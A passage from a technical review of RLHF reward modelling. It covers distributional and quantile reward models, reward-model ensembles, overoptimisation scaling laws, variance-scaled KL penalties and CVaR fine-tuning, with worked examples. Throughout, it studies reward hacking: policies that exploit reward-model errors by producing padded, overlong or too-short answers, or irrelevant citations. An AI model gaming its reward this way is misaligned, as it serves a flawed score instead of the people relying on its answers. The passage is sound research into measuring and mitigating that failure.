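Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness data lowered r², as expected. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. With the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. On the helpfulness data, the share of variance attributed to hidden context is therefore 11% with the first model and 37% with the second. This makes r² useful for comparing datasets with the same type of model, but much less useful for measuring how much people disagree.

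The main test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, into several reward models and counted how often each gave the harmful response the higher score. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

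| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Harmful response ranked higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
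| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the researchers ranked responses by the mean, both distributional models did worse than the standard model trained on the same data. They did better only when ranking used the 0.01-quantile. That switch cut the categorical model's rate by almost 19 points, but the fairer comparison is with the standard model's 25.1%, which gives a gain of about 12 points. The mean-and-variance model's gain over the standard model was about 5 points, or nine pairs out of 187. Both models were also about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard one.

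The quantile works here because the harmful responses tend to have a wide distribution. They look good by the helpfulness labels and bad by the harmlessness labels. For a normal distribution, the 0.01-quantile is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a polite refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its 0.01-quantile is −1.33, compared with −0.20 for the refusal.

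The experiment ranked existing responses and did not train a policy. Training would favour any response with a high 0.01-quantile, including responses whose spread the reward model underestimates. A fixed set of 187 pairs can't show how often a policy would find such responses.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to a method that learns a set of whole reward functions instead of a distribution for each response. The method starts with many random versions of a reward model's last layer. To select one, it goes through the comparisons in random order and discards the versions that get each comparison wrong, unless that would discard all of them. Each order gives priority to different annotators' choices, so repeated selection, with small random changes in between, yields versions that suit different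 groups. The average score over the set ranked the harmful response higher in 17.6% of pairs, and the 10th percentile did so in 15.0%. Helpfulness accuracy was around 66% in both cases. The paper's figures for distributional preference learning are identical to the original ones, so they do not appear to be an independent replication.

They also tested a Bayesian method that samples many reward functions compatible with the comparisons, so the spread of the samples represents model uncertainty. Using the 10th percentile barely lowered its rate, from 28.3% to 27.8%, and cut its helpfulness accuracy from 67.5% to 50.4%, about the level of guessing. This fits the view that pessimism about the wrong source of spread does little good. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that the method's Bradley–Terry assumption handles conflicting preferences badly.

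A set of whole reward functions also preserves information about who dislikes what. Suppose each of two steps in a task pleases one group and annoys another. The reward distribution for each step is the same whether one group loses twice or each group loses once. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this a problem for sequences of actions but not for single chatbot responses. A chatbot answers many prompts, though, and a penalty applied to each response separately can't reflect whether the same minority loses every time.

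### Quantile reward models

Ratings are more informative than comparisons because they record how good each response is as well as which one is better. Dorka's quantile reward model uses ratings in two training stages. Both stages rely on a language model with 8 billion parameters, called the backbone, to turn text into a list of numerical features. Dorka took the backbone from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and kept it frozen, so he could compute the features once and reuse them.

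The first stage estimates a distribution for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, from ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 linear models to the features, one for each quantile level from 0.05 to 0.95, or 361 models in all. Each minimises the pinball loss. If y is the actual rating and q is the predicted quantile at level τ, the loss is

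τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At level 0.2, a prediction one point too high has a loss of 0.8, while one a point too low has a loss of 0.2. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per point for every rating above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ per point for every rating below it. The two effects balance when a fraction τ of the ratings lie below q, which makes q the τ-quantile. For the fasting plan, which seven people rated 10 and three people rated 0, predicting 10 at level 0.2 gives an average loss of 2.4. Predicting 0 gives 1.4, so training leads to a prediction of 0. At level 0.5, predicting 10 gives the lower loss.

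Because a separate model predicts each quantile, the predictions can be in the wrong order, with the 0.05-quantile above the 0.10-quantile. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises quantile reward models for such crossings and for unstable tails.

The second stage trains a gating network, a small neural network that reads only the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight g_m. The weights sum to one. The final quantile at each level is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at that level:

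Q(τ) = Σ g_m Q_m(τ).

Dorka trained the gating network on comparisons, using the mean of the final distribution as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and keeping the quantile models fixed.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the quantile reward model reached 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single score for each of the same attributes, reached 90.8, and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied the backbone reached 83.6. Most of the improvement over the Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't require predicting a distribution. ArmoRM also did better in the safety category, with 92.2 against 91.1. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark results, a later version of Dorka's model is ahead of ArmoRM on three of six scores and behind on the other three. These benchmarks compare single scores, so they don't test whether the predicted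 spread is right.

It is also unclear how much of the spread comes from disagreement. The first stage learns how ratings vary among responses with similar features. Those ratings may differ because people disagree or because one response contains an error that the frozen features don't capture. Dorka leaves it to future work to train on raw, conflicting ratings of the same response.

Wang and colleagues compared a learned distribution with repeated human ratings. Their reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a set of attribute scores. They repeated this process 32 times to sample the reward distribution. For helpfulness, rated from 0 to 4, the learned distributions were on average 0.80 points away from the distribution of human ratings, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that gave every response the same distribution. For correctness, the model was also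 closer than the baseline on this measure, but farther away on two other measures of distance.

The learned distributions had several separate peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high human ratings, and for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point. The model detects disagreement, but a penalty based on its predicted disagreement would also fall on many responses that people judge alike.

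A second dataset in the same study suggests that people disagree more about quality than about harm. Annotators gave opposite verdicts on overall preference in 46% of comparisons but agreed fully about harmlessness in 87% of cases. If few responses were harmful, that agreement is not very informative. Even so, a penalty on disagreement between people may often penalise differences of taste, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly penalised conflict between criteria.

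### How averaging quantiles hides a conflict

Dorka calls the final distribution a mixture of the attribute distributions, but a weighted sum of quantiles is not a mixture. The following calculation is not in his paper. Suppose a response certainly scores 1 for helpfulness and certainly scores 0 for harmlessness, and the gating network weights the two equally. Every helpfulness quantile is 1 and every harmlessness quantile is 0, so the weighted sum is 0.5 at every level. This is the distribution of a response that certainly deserves 0.5, and it no longer shows that the criteria conflict.

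A true mixture would choose one of the criteria at random, with the weights as probabilities. The helpful but harmful response would then have equal chances of scoring 1 and 0. Its mean is still 0.5, but its variance is 0.25 and its 0.05-quantile is 0. With k = 2, its exponential utility is −0.57, compared with −0.37 for a certain 0.5. Under Dorka's formula, this response ties with one that is mediocre on both criteria, and no risk measure can distinguish them afterwards.

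The formula does preserve the spread of ratings within each attribute. It gives the distribution of the weighted total score, assuming the attributes rise and fall together, so a reader who rates a response low on one attribute rates it low on all. The penalty therefore applies to responses whose ratings vary within an attribute, but not to responses that do well on one attribute and badly on another.

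Replacing the sum with a mixture would be easy, but a mixture makes sense only for criteria on which a low score is a real failure. The 19 attributes include complexity and verbosity, on which a short, simple answer can score low without being bad. If the gating network gave complexity a weight of 6%, a low complexity score alone could determine the 0.05-quantile.

### Separate scores for each criterion

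If developers know which criterion decided each comparison, they can train a separate reward model for each criterion and choose how to combine the scores. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was flagged for safety or the response's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A response therefore could not make up for a very low safety score by being more helpful.

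The results of Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that this approach is hard to beat when the labels exist. Their harmlessness model ranked the harmful response higher in only 3.7% of pairs, compared with 13.4% for the best distributional model, and their helpfulness model had the best helpfulness accuracy. Using each model where it applies might keep both advantages, although they did not test this. It would require choosing the right model each time, because the harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than guessing.

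One argument for using a distribution instead of separate models is that the data often lacks labels showing which criterion or group each judgement reflects. Annotators who interpret the same instructions differently are in effect using different criteria, and nobody records which. Separate models also cover only the criteria that developers thought of in advance. Modelling groups of people separately would require developers to know which group each annotator belongs to, and the relevant groups may not be obvious.

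### Policy training and independent judges

To show that penalising disagreement improves a language model, researchers would need to train a policy on a pessimistic score and evaluate the results with something other than the reward model. Dorka fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and then trained two policies with his quantile reward model. The reward for one was the mean of the distribution, and the reward for the other was a pessimistic score, the exponential utility averaged over the quantiles.

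Dorka used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. His experiment sampled two responses per prompt, so training made the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely.

The risk-averse policy ended with higher predicted quantiles than the other policy at levels from 0.05 to 0.25, and a similar mean reward. Dorka concludes that the risk-averse policy gives fewer very poor responses. But the predicted quantiles came from the same reward model that supplied the training reward, so they show that training raised the quantity it was meant to raise, without establishing that people would find fewer of the responses poor.

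Scores from a training reward can differ from outside judgements. *VC-Soup* (2026) studies training for several values at once. In its experiments, one method that adds up the losses for different values sometimes had competitive reward-model scores but low win rates when GPT-4 judged the responses. This may be because the method exploits quirks of the reward models. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also uses a separate judge, GPT-4o, to compare the policies' responses to 500 prompts after PPO training. However, it studies how to combine comparisons with attribute ratings, not how to penalise disagreement.

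Wang and colleagues trained a policy with a distributional reward model and evaluated it on outside benchmarks. For comparison, they trained policies from the same starting language model, changing only the reward model. On MT-Bench, where a separate language model grades the answers, the policy trained with their reward model scored 74.8, compared with 73.6 for the Bradley–Terry model behind Dorka's backbone and 71.5 for ArmoRM. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0, respectively. These gains did not come from risk aversion, because the reward was the mean of the sampled scores.

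They tried a pessimistic score only for choosing among responses a policy had already produced. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved the choice in all nine settings, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The gains were no larger for harmlessness than for helpfulness, although a more cautious score would seem most useful for harmlessness.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) tests risk aversion in a different kind of training, preference games, in which a policy does well if its responses beat an opponent's. On ordinary prompts, the risk-averse policies, which used entropic risk or CVaR, were largely indistinguishable from risk-neutral ones. On a set of conflict prompts, and more clearly on the 100 most severe unsafe prompts, the risk-averse policies had fewer prompts with a low win rate for safety, while their win rates for general preference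 were about the same. A test on ordinary prompts alone could have missed this benefit.

The most direct human evidence comes from *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They trained no policy but had several people rate each candidate response to a prompt, then used one group's ratings to select a response and another's to evaluate it. Selecting by entropic risk instead of the mean raised the average human rating from 7.56 to 7.84 overall and from 6.73 to 7.36 over the worst 10% of prompts. A variant that picks the least contested response among those with close to the best entropic score gained 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement and 1.04 points on the fifth with the most.

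The higher average is surprising, since a risk-averse rule should give up some average reward for a better lower tail. Sampling error is a likely explanation. With only a few raters, a contested response can have a high average by chance, and Zou and colleagues show that the uncertainty about a response's true average grows with the spread of its ratings. Avoiding contested responses therefore also avoids some overestimated ones. With many raters, this benefit would shrink and the usual trade-off between average reward and risk would return.

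Few developers can collect several human ratings for every response. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reworded each response several times and measured how much a reward model's score changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they controlled for response length and average reward. This measure can help find prompts that people disagree about, but it may also reflect the reward model's uncertainty.

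*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes ignoring contested responses instead of penalising them. The method uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two judges' ratings of a response differ by more than a threshold, the method replaces its reward with the average reward of the uncontested responses. Suppose that average is 6 and the judges rate a contested response 10 and 6. Training on the mean rating of 8 would make the response more likely, while a heavy penalty on spread might lower its score to 4 and make it less likely. A reward of 6 equals the group's average, so it does neither. This is sensible when the disagreement means that the ratings are unreliable, but if it means that some people find the response harmful, the method does nothing to discourage it.

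## Penalising doubt about the reward model

A reward model can misjudge a response that people agree about, because its training data contains few similar responses. A penalty on model uncertainty lowers the reward for such a response when its score is uncertain given the comparisons in the training data.

### How maximising a score selects its errors

Suppose a policy can answer a question in three ways. A clear answer has a true reward of 6, a vague answer 5, and a page of impressive but irrelevant citations 3. The reward model scores the first two correctly. Its training data contains almost nothing like the page of citations, and it scores that page either 4 points too high or 4 points too low, with equal probability.

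Every response's score is right on average. But half the time the error is positive and the citations score 7, so a policy trained to maximise the score will choose them. The other half of the time the error is negative and the citations score −1, so the policy does not choose them and the low errors never offset the high ones. Across both cases, the chosen response has an average score of 6.5 but an average true reward of only 4.5, which is worse than the 4.67 from choosing at random.

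A variance penalty can prevent this. The citations' score has a variance of 16, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty lowers a score of 7 to 5.4, and the policy chooses the clear answer in both cases. However, the developer needs an estimate of that variance, and a single reward model outputs only the score.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated a similar choice between three responses. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and compared the resulting policies with the starting policy, which gives each response equally often. Policies that ignored the variance did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for policies that used it. In their example, as in the one above, the response with the least reliable score is also the worst. If it were the best, the penalty would reduce the true reward.

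Selecting for errors does not always make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Harder optimisation then keeps raising the true reward, but by less than it raises the score.

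A fall in true reward must therefore come from another kind of error. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to responses outside the training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may learn to favour length and keep favouring it when extra length no longer helps.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than people could cheaply supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

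They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

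Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect as stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The PPO formula also fitted these methods' results when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score.

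More comparisons shrink model uncertainty, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They also proved that, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

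σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 24%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

### Ways to estimate model uncertainty

The usual ensemble consists of several copies of one pretrained language model, each trained on the same comparisons with a different random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. The spread of the copies' scores measures how much a score depends on these random choices. It can understate the real doubt, because all the copies start from the same pretrained features. Five reward models require about five times the training compute and memory of one,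 and each must score every response during policy training.

Developers can also vary the pretraining seed, which makes the ensemble members more diverse. But pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so this is rarely practical for large models.

An ensemble needs less compute and memory if its members share one network and differ only in the output layer. Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model with 2 billion parameters for 51 hours, froze everything except the output layer, and then trained ten output layers in parallel in another 7 hours. The ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of the 90 needed for ten full models. On four sets of benchmark responses, the ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. The differences between the scores of two responses also varied, so the output layers disagreed about more than the zero point of the scale.

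Because the output layers all use the same features, their spread does not measure uncertainty about the features themselves. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions throughout the network, worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. Another way to save computation is to average the members' weights into one reward model. This can make the score more reliable, but it leaves no spread to penalise.

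A Bayesian last layer calculates the spread instead of sampling it. The reward is a weighted sum of the response's features φ, and the method learns a normal distribution over the weights, with covariance matrix S. The reward is then also normally distributed, with variance φᵀSφ. Suppose one feature records clarity and another records citations. If the training comparisons provide much evidence about the weight on clarity but little about the weight on citations, S might have 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with features (1, 0) would then have a reward variance of 0.01, while one with (1, 1) would have a variance of 4.01.

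Hahami and colleagues estimate that computing the spread requires one pass through the network plus a matrix calculation that grows with the square of the number of features. With 2,048 features, this calculation takes about 4 million multiplications, a small number compared with running the language model. The spread measures how poorly the comparisons cover a combination of features. If no feature distinguishes relevant citations from irrelevant ones, the spread gives no warning about the difference.

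A single network can also predict both the mean and the variance of the reward. Hahami and colleagues describe a method by Sun and colleagues (2025) that extends the Bradley–Terry model to output a reward distribution and penalises the policy for uncertainty. It needs little more compute than an ordinary reward model. However, as in distributional preference learning, the variance probably reflects inconsistent choices more than limited data. The predicted variance is also an extrapolation for responses unlike the training data, so it may be as wrong as the predicted mean.

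### What ensembles prevented

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy 1.4 billion. They trained five proxies with different seeds on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The policy's reward was the mean of the five scores, their minimum, or the mean minus a variance penalty.

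In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With clean labels, simply averaging the ensemble's scores also produced this gain, so much of it probably came from averaging out individual errors rather than from pessimism. With noisy labels, averaging led to overoptimisation, while taking the minimum score or penalising variance between the models did not.

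Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic scores reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reports less overoptimisation under PPO with an ensemble of only three output layers on a shared network.

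In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion. They trained reward models on human comparisons for dialogue and summarisation, and on labelled examples for the factual consistency of summaries. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

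The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest summarisation models, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But in dialogue and summarisation, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during RLHF as the policy adapted to one reward model. Similar accuracy on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that two reward models will behave alike under optimisation.

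Eisenstein and colleagues also addressed the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 1 and 2, while another scores them 11 and 10. The minimum is 1 for the first response and 2 for the second, so the ranking depends entirely on the first member, only because its scale starts lower. The researchers added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

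Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members had different fine-tuning seeds. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Even the best ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Training for factual consistency made summaries too short, training for summary quality made them too long, and the dialogue assistant overused formulaic answer formats.

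The results may differ partly because the studies measured success differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defines the true reward, so if it overrates long answers in the same way as the proxies, longer answers count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues had already warned that reward models may be substantially correlated. An experiment with a gold model cannot detect errors that the gold model shares, so it can only show whether an ensemble removes the others.

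### Making uncertain changes more expensive

Banerjee and colleagues keep the average score as the reward and change the KL penalty. They multiply the charge for each response by the variance σ² of its score, so the policy maximises

E[r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

The table applies this to the earlier example when the citations happen to score 7. The reference policy gives all three responses equally often, β is 1, and the two reliable scores have a variance of 1.

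| Response | True reward | Score | Variance | Frequency with ordinary KL penalty | Frequency with variance-scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 6 | 6 | 1 | 24% | 63% |
| Vague answer | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9% | 23% |
| Page of citations | 3 | 7 | 16 | 67% | 14% |

The average true reward is 3.9 with the ordinary penalty and 5.3 with the scaled one, compared with 4.67 for the reference policy.

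The frequencies in the last column come from setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r − ν)/(βσ²) − 1),

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Banerjee and colleagues instead state that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)). That is correct only when all the variances are equal. In the example, their formula would give the citations a frequency of 0.3%, but if every reward were 10 points lower it would give them 97%, although such a shift should change nothing. Their training algorithm uses the objective directly, so the experiments do not rely on the formula.

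In this method's exact solution, a response's frequency approaches 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference frequency as the variance grows, whatever its score. A pessimistic score with a variance penalty would lower the reward further and could almost eliminate the response.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method. With GPT-2 and the ten-output ensemble, the two methods had statistically indistinguishable average rewards, but the share of policies that did worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%. A larger reward model supplied the "true" rewards. In the other six experiments, a language model estimated the range of scores that a diverse population might give, so those results concern simulated disagreement, not model uncertainty.

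A stronger KL penalty may account for some of the improvement. The ordinary runs used a coefficient of 1, while the ensemble's variance averaged above 4 on benchmark responses. If the variance was similar for GPT-2's responses, the variance-aware runs had a KL penalty several times as strong. A comparison with a uniformly larger β would show how much the variance estimates themselves contributed.

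### Lowering the weight instead of the reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the influence of uncertain responses on the policy update. Its reward model predicts quantiles of the rating a response would get and uses the median as the reward. A procedure called conformal prediction then turns the quantiles into an interval. It uses held-out ratings to find how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to include the actual rating in 90% of cases. The uncertainty of a new response is the width of the shortest interval that spans this many gaps.

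Pan and colleagues apply the widths in GRPO. Ordinary GRPO divides the difference between a response's reward rᵢ and its group's average μ by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update. Their version is

s² / (s² + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − μ) / s,

where nᵢ² is a noise variance calculated from the width of the interval, and s² is the group's reward variance minus its average noise variance. The fraction at the front is close to one for a reliable score and close to zero for a very uncertain one.

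Their example is a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. A concise, helpful response scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the helpful response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others, the new formula lowers the padded response's advantage to about +0.40, but it also lowers the helpful response's advantage to about −0.22.

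Training would still encourage the padded response and discourage the helpful one, because a weight can only shrink an update and the inflated score of 20 still counts fully in the group's average. Lowering the reward can reverse the update. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.15, the padded response scores 5, the helpful one scores 7.85 and the average falls to about 5.1. The helpful response is now above average and the padded one slightly below.

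The two approaches also have opposite effects on a response with a low but uncertain score. A smaller weight makes training discourage the response less, while a reward penalty makes training discourage it more. Lowering the weight is reasonable when the reward model is equally likely to err in either direction, because it avoids punishing a response for being unusual. When the policy is finding responses that the reward model overrates, most errors in its high scores are overestimates, so lowering the reward protects better.

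The intervals are meant to cover the ratings in the datasets, so their width reflects any inconsistency in those ratings as well as doubt about the reward model. The 90% coverage applies only to responses like those in the held-out data, and training moves the policy away from them. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model's predictions, which were more accurate where the intervals were narrow. They leave a wider evaluation of policy training to future work.

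### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score the page of citations 7, although its true reward is 3. The mean, the minimum, CVaR and the entropic score are all 7, and the variance is zero. Increasing λ does not help, and neither does adding a sixth reward model with the same error. Each model's error has a part shared by all the models and a part of its own, and only the second part makes their scores differ. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their method lowers the risk of doing worse than the reference policy, but they avoid this problem by assuming that errors average zero and that their variances are known.

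Penalising disagreement between reward models could even make their shared errors more prominent. Once the policy avoids responses that the models score differently, the remaining high scores must come from true quality or from errors that all the models share.

Different pretraining seeds can make some errors less common, but not those that come from the comparisons. If annotators often choose the longer or more confident answer without checking it, every reward model that fits their choices will tend to score such answers higher. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the models' uncertainty without correcting this bias.

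New comparisons between the policy's current responses can reveal an error that the spread does not, provided annotators recognise it. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of collecting these comparisons repeatedly. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a final gold score b·d·log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They expect the prediction to fail when the rounds become very short.

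### When extreme errors are too common

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls only slowly as its size increases.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy and is unrelated to true quality. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that copies the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives a response with such an error has an average score at least 1,000 points higher, but its true reward is no better. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02. Policies that choose even more overrated responses, even less often, can raise the score without limit while the KL divergence approaches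 zero.

This cannot happen with normally distributed errors, because an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof limits the average error to √(2·KL) standard deviations, or 0.2 for the same KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error, though they expect that other sources of reward could have heavy tails. Their result also shows only which policies exist, not that training would find them, and a response with a probability of 10⁻¹² would almost never be sampled.

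Pessimism helps if the extreme errors are specific to individual reward models. If one of five models overrates a response by t points and the other four agree on its true reward, the mean rises by t/5 and the variance is 0.16t². With λ = 0.1, the variance penalty cancels the gain at t = 12.5, and larger errors push the response's score below its true reward. Taking the minimum of the five rewards ignores the error. With the plain mean, the policy can still exploit the error, but it needs one five times as large to gain as much as it would from a single reward model.

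Taking the minimum has no effect if all five models share the same errors. If their errors are independent and heavy-tailed, it makes exploitation harder but still possible. The probability that every error exceeds t is then 1/t¹⁰, which falls much faster than 1/t² but is still a heavy tail. The policy in the calculation above could still raise its score by 1,000 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.13 instead of 0.02.

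Capping the reward removes the upper tail even when the errors are shared, and it requires no estimate of uncertainty. Exponential utility has a similar effect because −exp(−k r) never rises above zero, so raising an already high score adds little utility. But training also distinguishes less between good and excellent responses, and a response overrated by only a few points can still score well.

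## Penalising the worst responses a policy samples

The last source of spread in the reward is the policy, which samples its responses at random. Even if each response has one known reward, a prompt has a distribution of rewards because the policy might give different responses to it.

In the painkiller example, 2% of the policy's answers give a dangerous dose and have a reward of 0, and the rest have a reward of 8. Halving the share of dangerous answers raises the average reward from 7.84 to 7.92. It raises CVaR at level 0.1 from 6.4 to 7.2, a gain ten times as large, because CVaR averages over only the worst tenth of the responses.

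Ordinary RLHF gives the policy no incentive to keep the dangerous answers, though, because always giving the best response to a prompt maximises both the average reward and CVaR at every level. The two objectives conflict only if something prevents this, such as the KL penalty or a network too small to handle every prompt well. Even with a KL penalty, the conflict can be slight. If the reference policy gives the dangerous dose 2% of the time, the policy that maximises the ordinary objective with β = 1 gives it about seven times in a million.

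The stronger argument for targeting the tail is therefore that, in practice, dangerous answers rarely appear in a batch and barely change its average reward, so training may stop long before it removes them.

### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to RLHF and called the method Risk-Averse RLHF. They start from the CVaR policy gradient. A policy-gradient algorithm makes each sampled response more or less likely according to a weight, which ordinarily depends on how high the reward is. In the CVaR version, with a batch of B responses, response i has the weight

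(Rᵢ − q) / (αB) if Rᵢ ≤ q, and 0 otherwise,

where Rᵢ is its reward and q is the α-quantile of the batch. Suppose ten responses have rewards of 0, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and α is 0.3. Then q is 5, the worst response has a weight of −1.67, the second worst has −0.67, and the rest have zero. Training makes the two worst responses less likely and ignores differences among the others.

This rule can leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from. If a fifth of the responses score 0, the 0.1-quantile is also 0, so every weight at α = 0.1 is zero. CVaR at that level stays at 0 until fewer than a tenth of the responses are bad, so smaller improvements go unrewarded. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the batch would also contain better responses, so the bad ones would have negative weights.

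Chaudhary and colleagues stress that a policy must see successful responses early in training. They therefore start with a model fine-tuned only on positive or non-toxic text, and they introduce risk aversion gradually, following a method that Greenberg and colleagues developed in 2022 for other reinforcement learning problems. The first updates use the whole batch. The number of responses used then falls linearly until only the αB lowest-scoring ones remain. With 1,000 updates, a batch of 100 and α = 0.4, training might use all 100 responses for the first 30 updates, 70 at update 490, and 40 from update 950 onwards.

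The actual algorithm is simpler than the CVaR policy gradient. It ranks the responses in a batch, discards the higher-scoring ones and passes the rest to PPO. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction, so it can still reinforce one of the remaining responses if it scores better than predicted.

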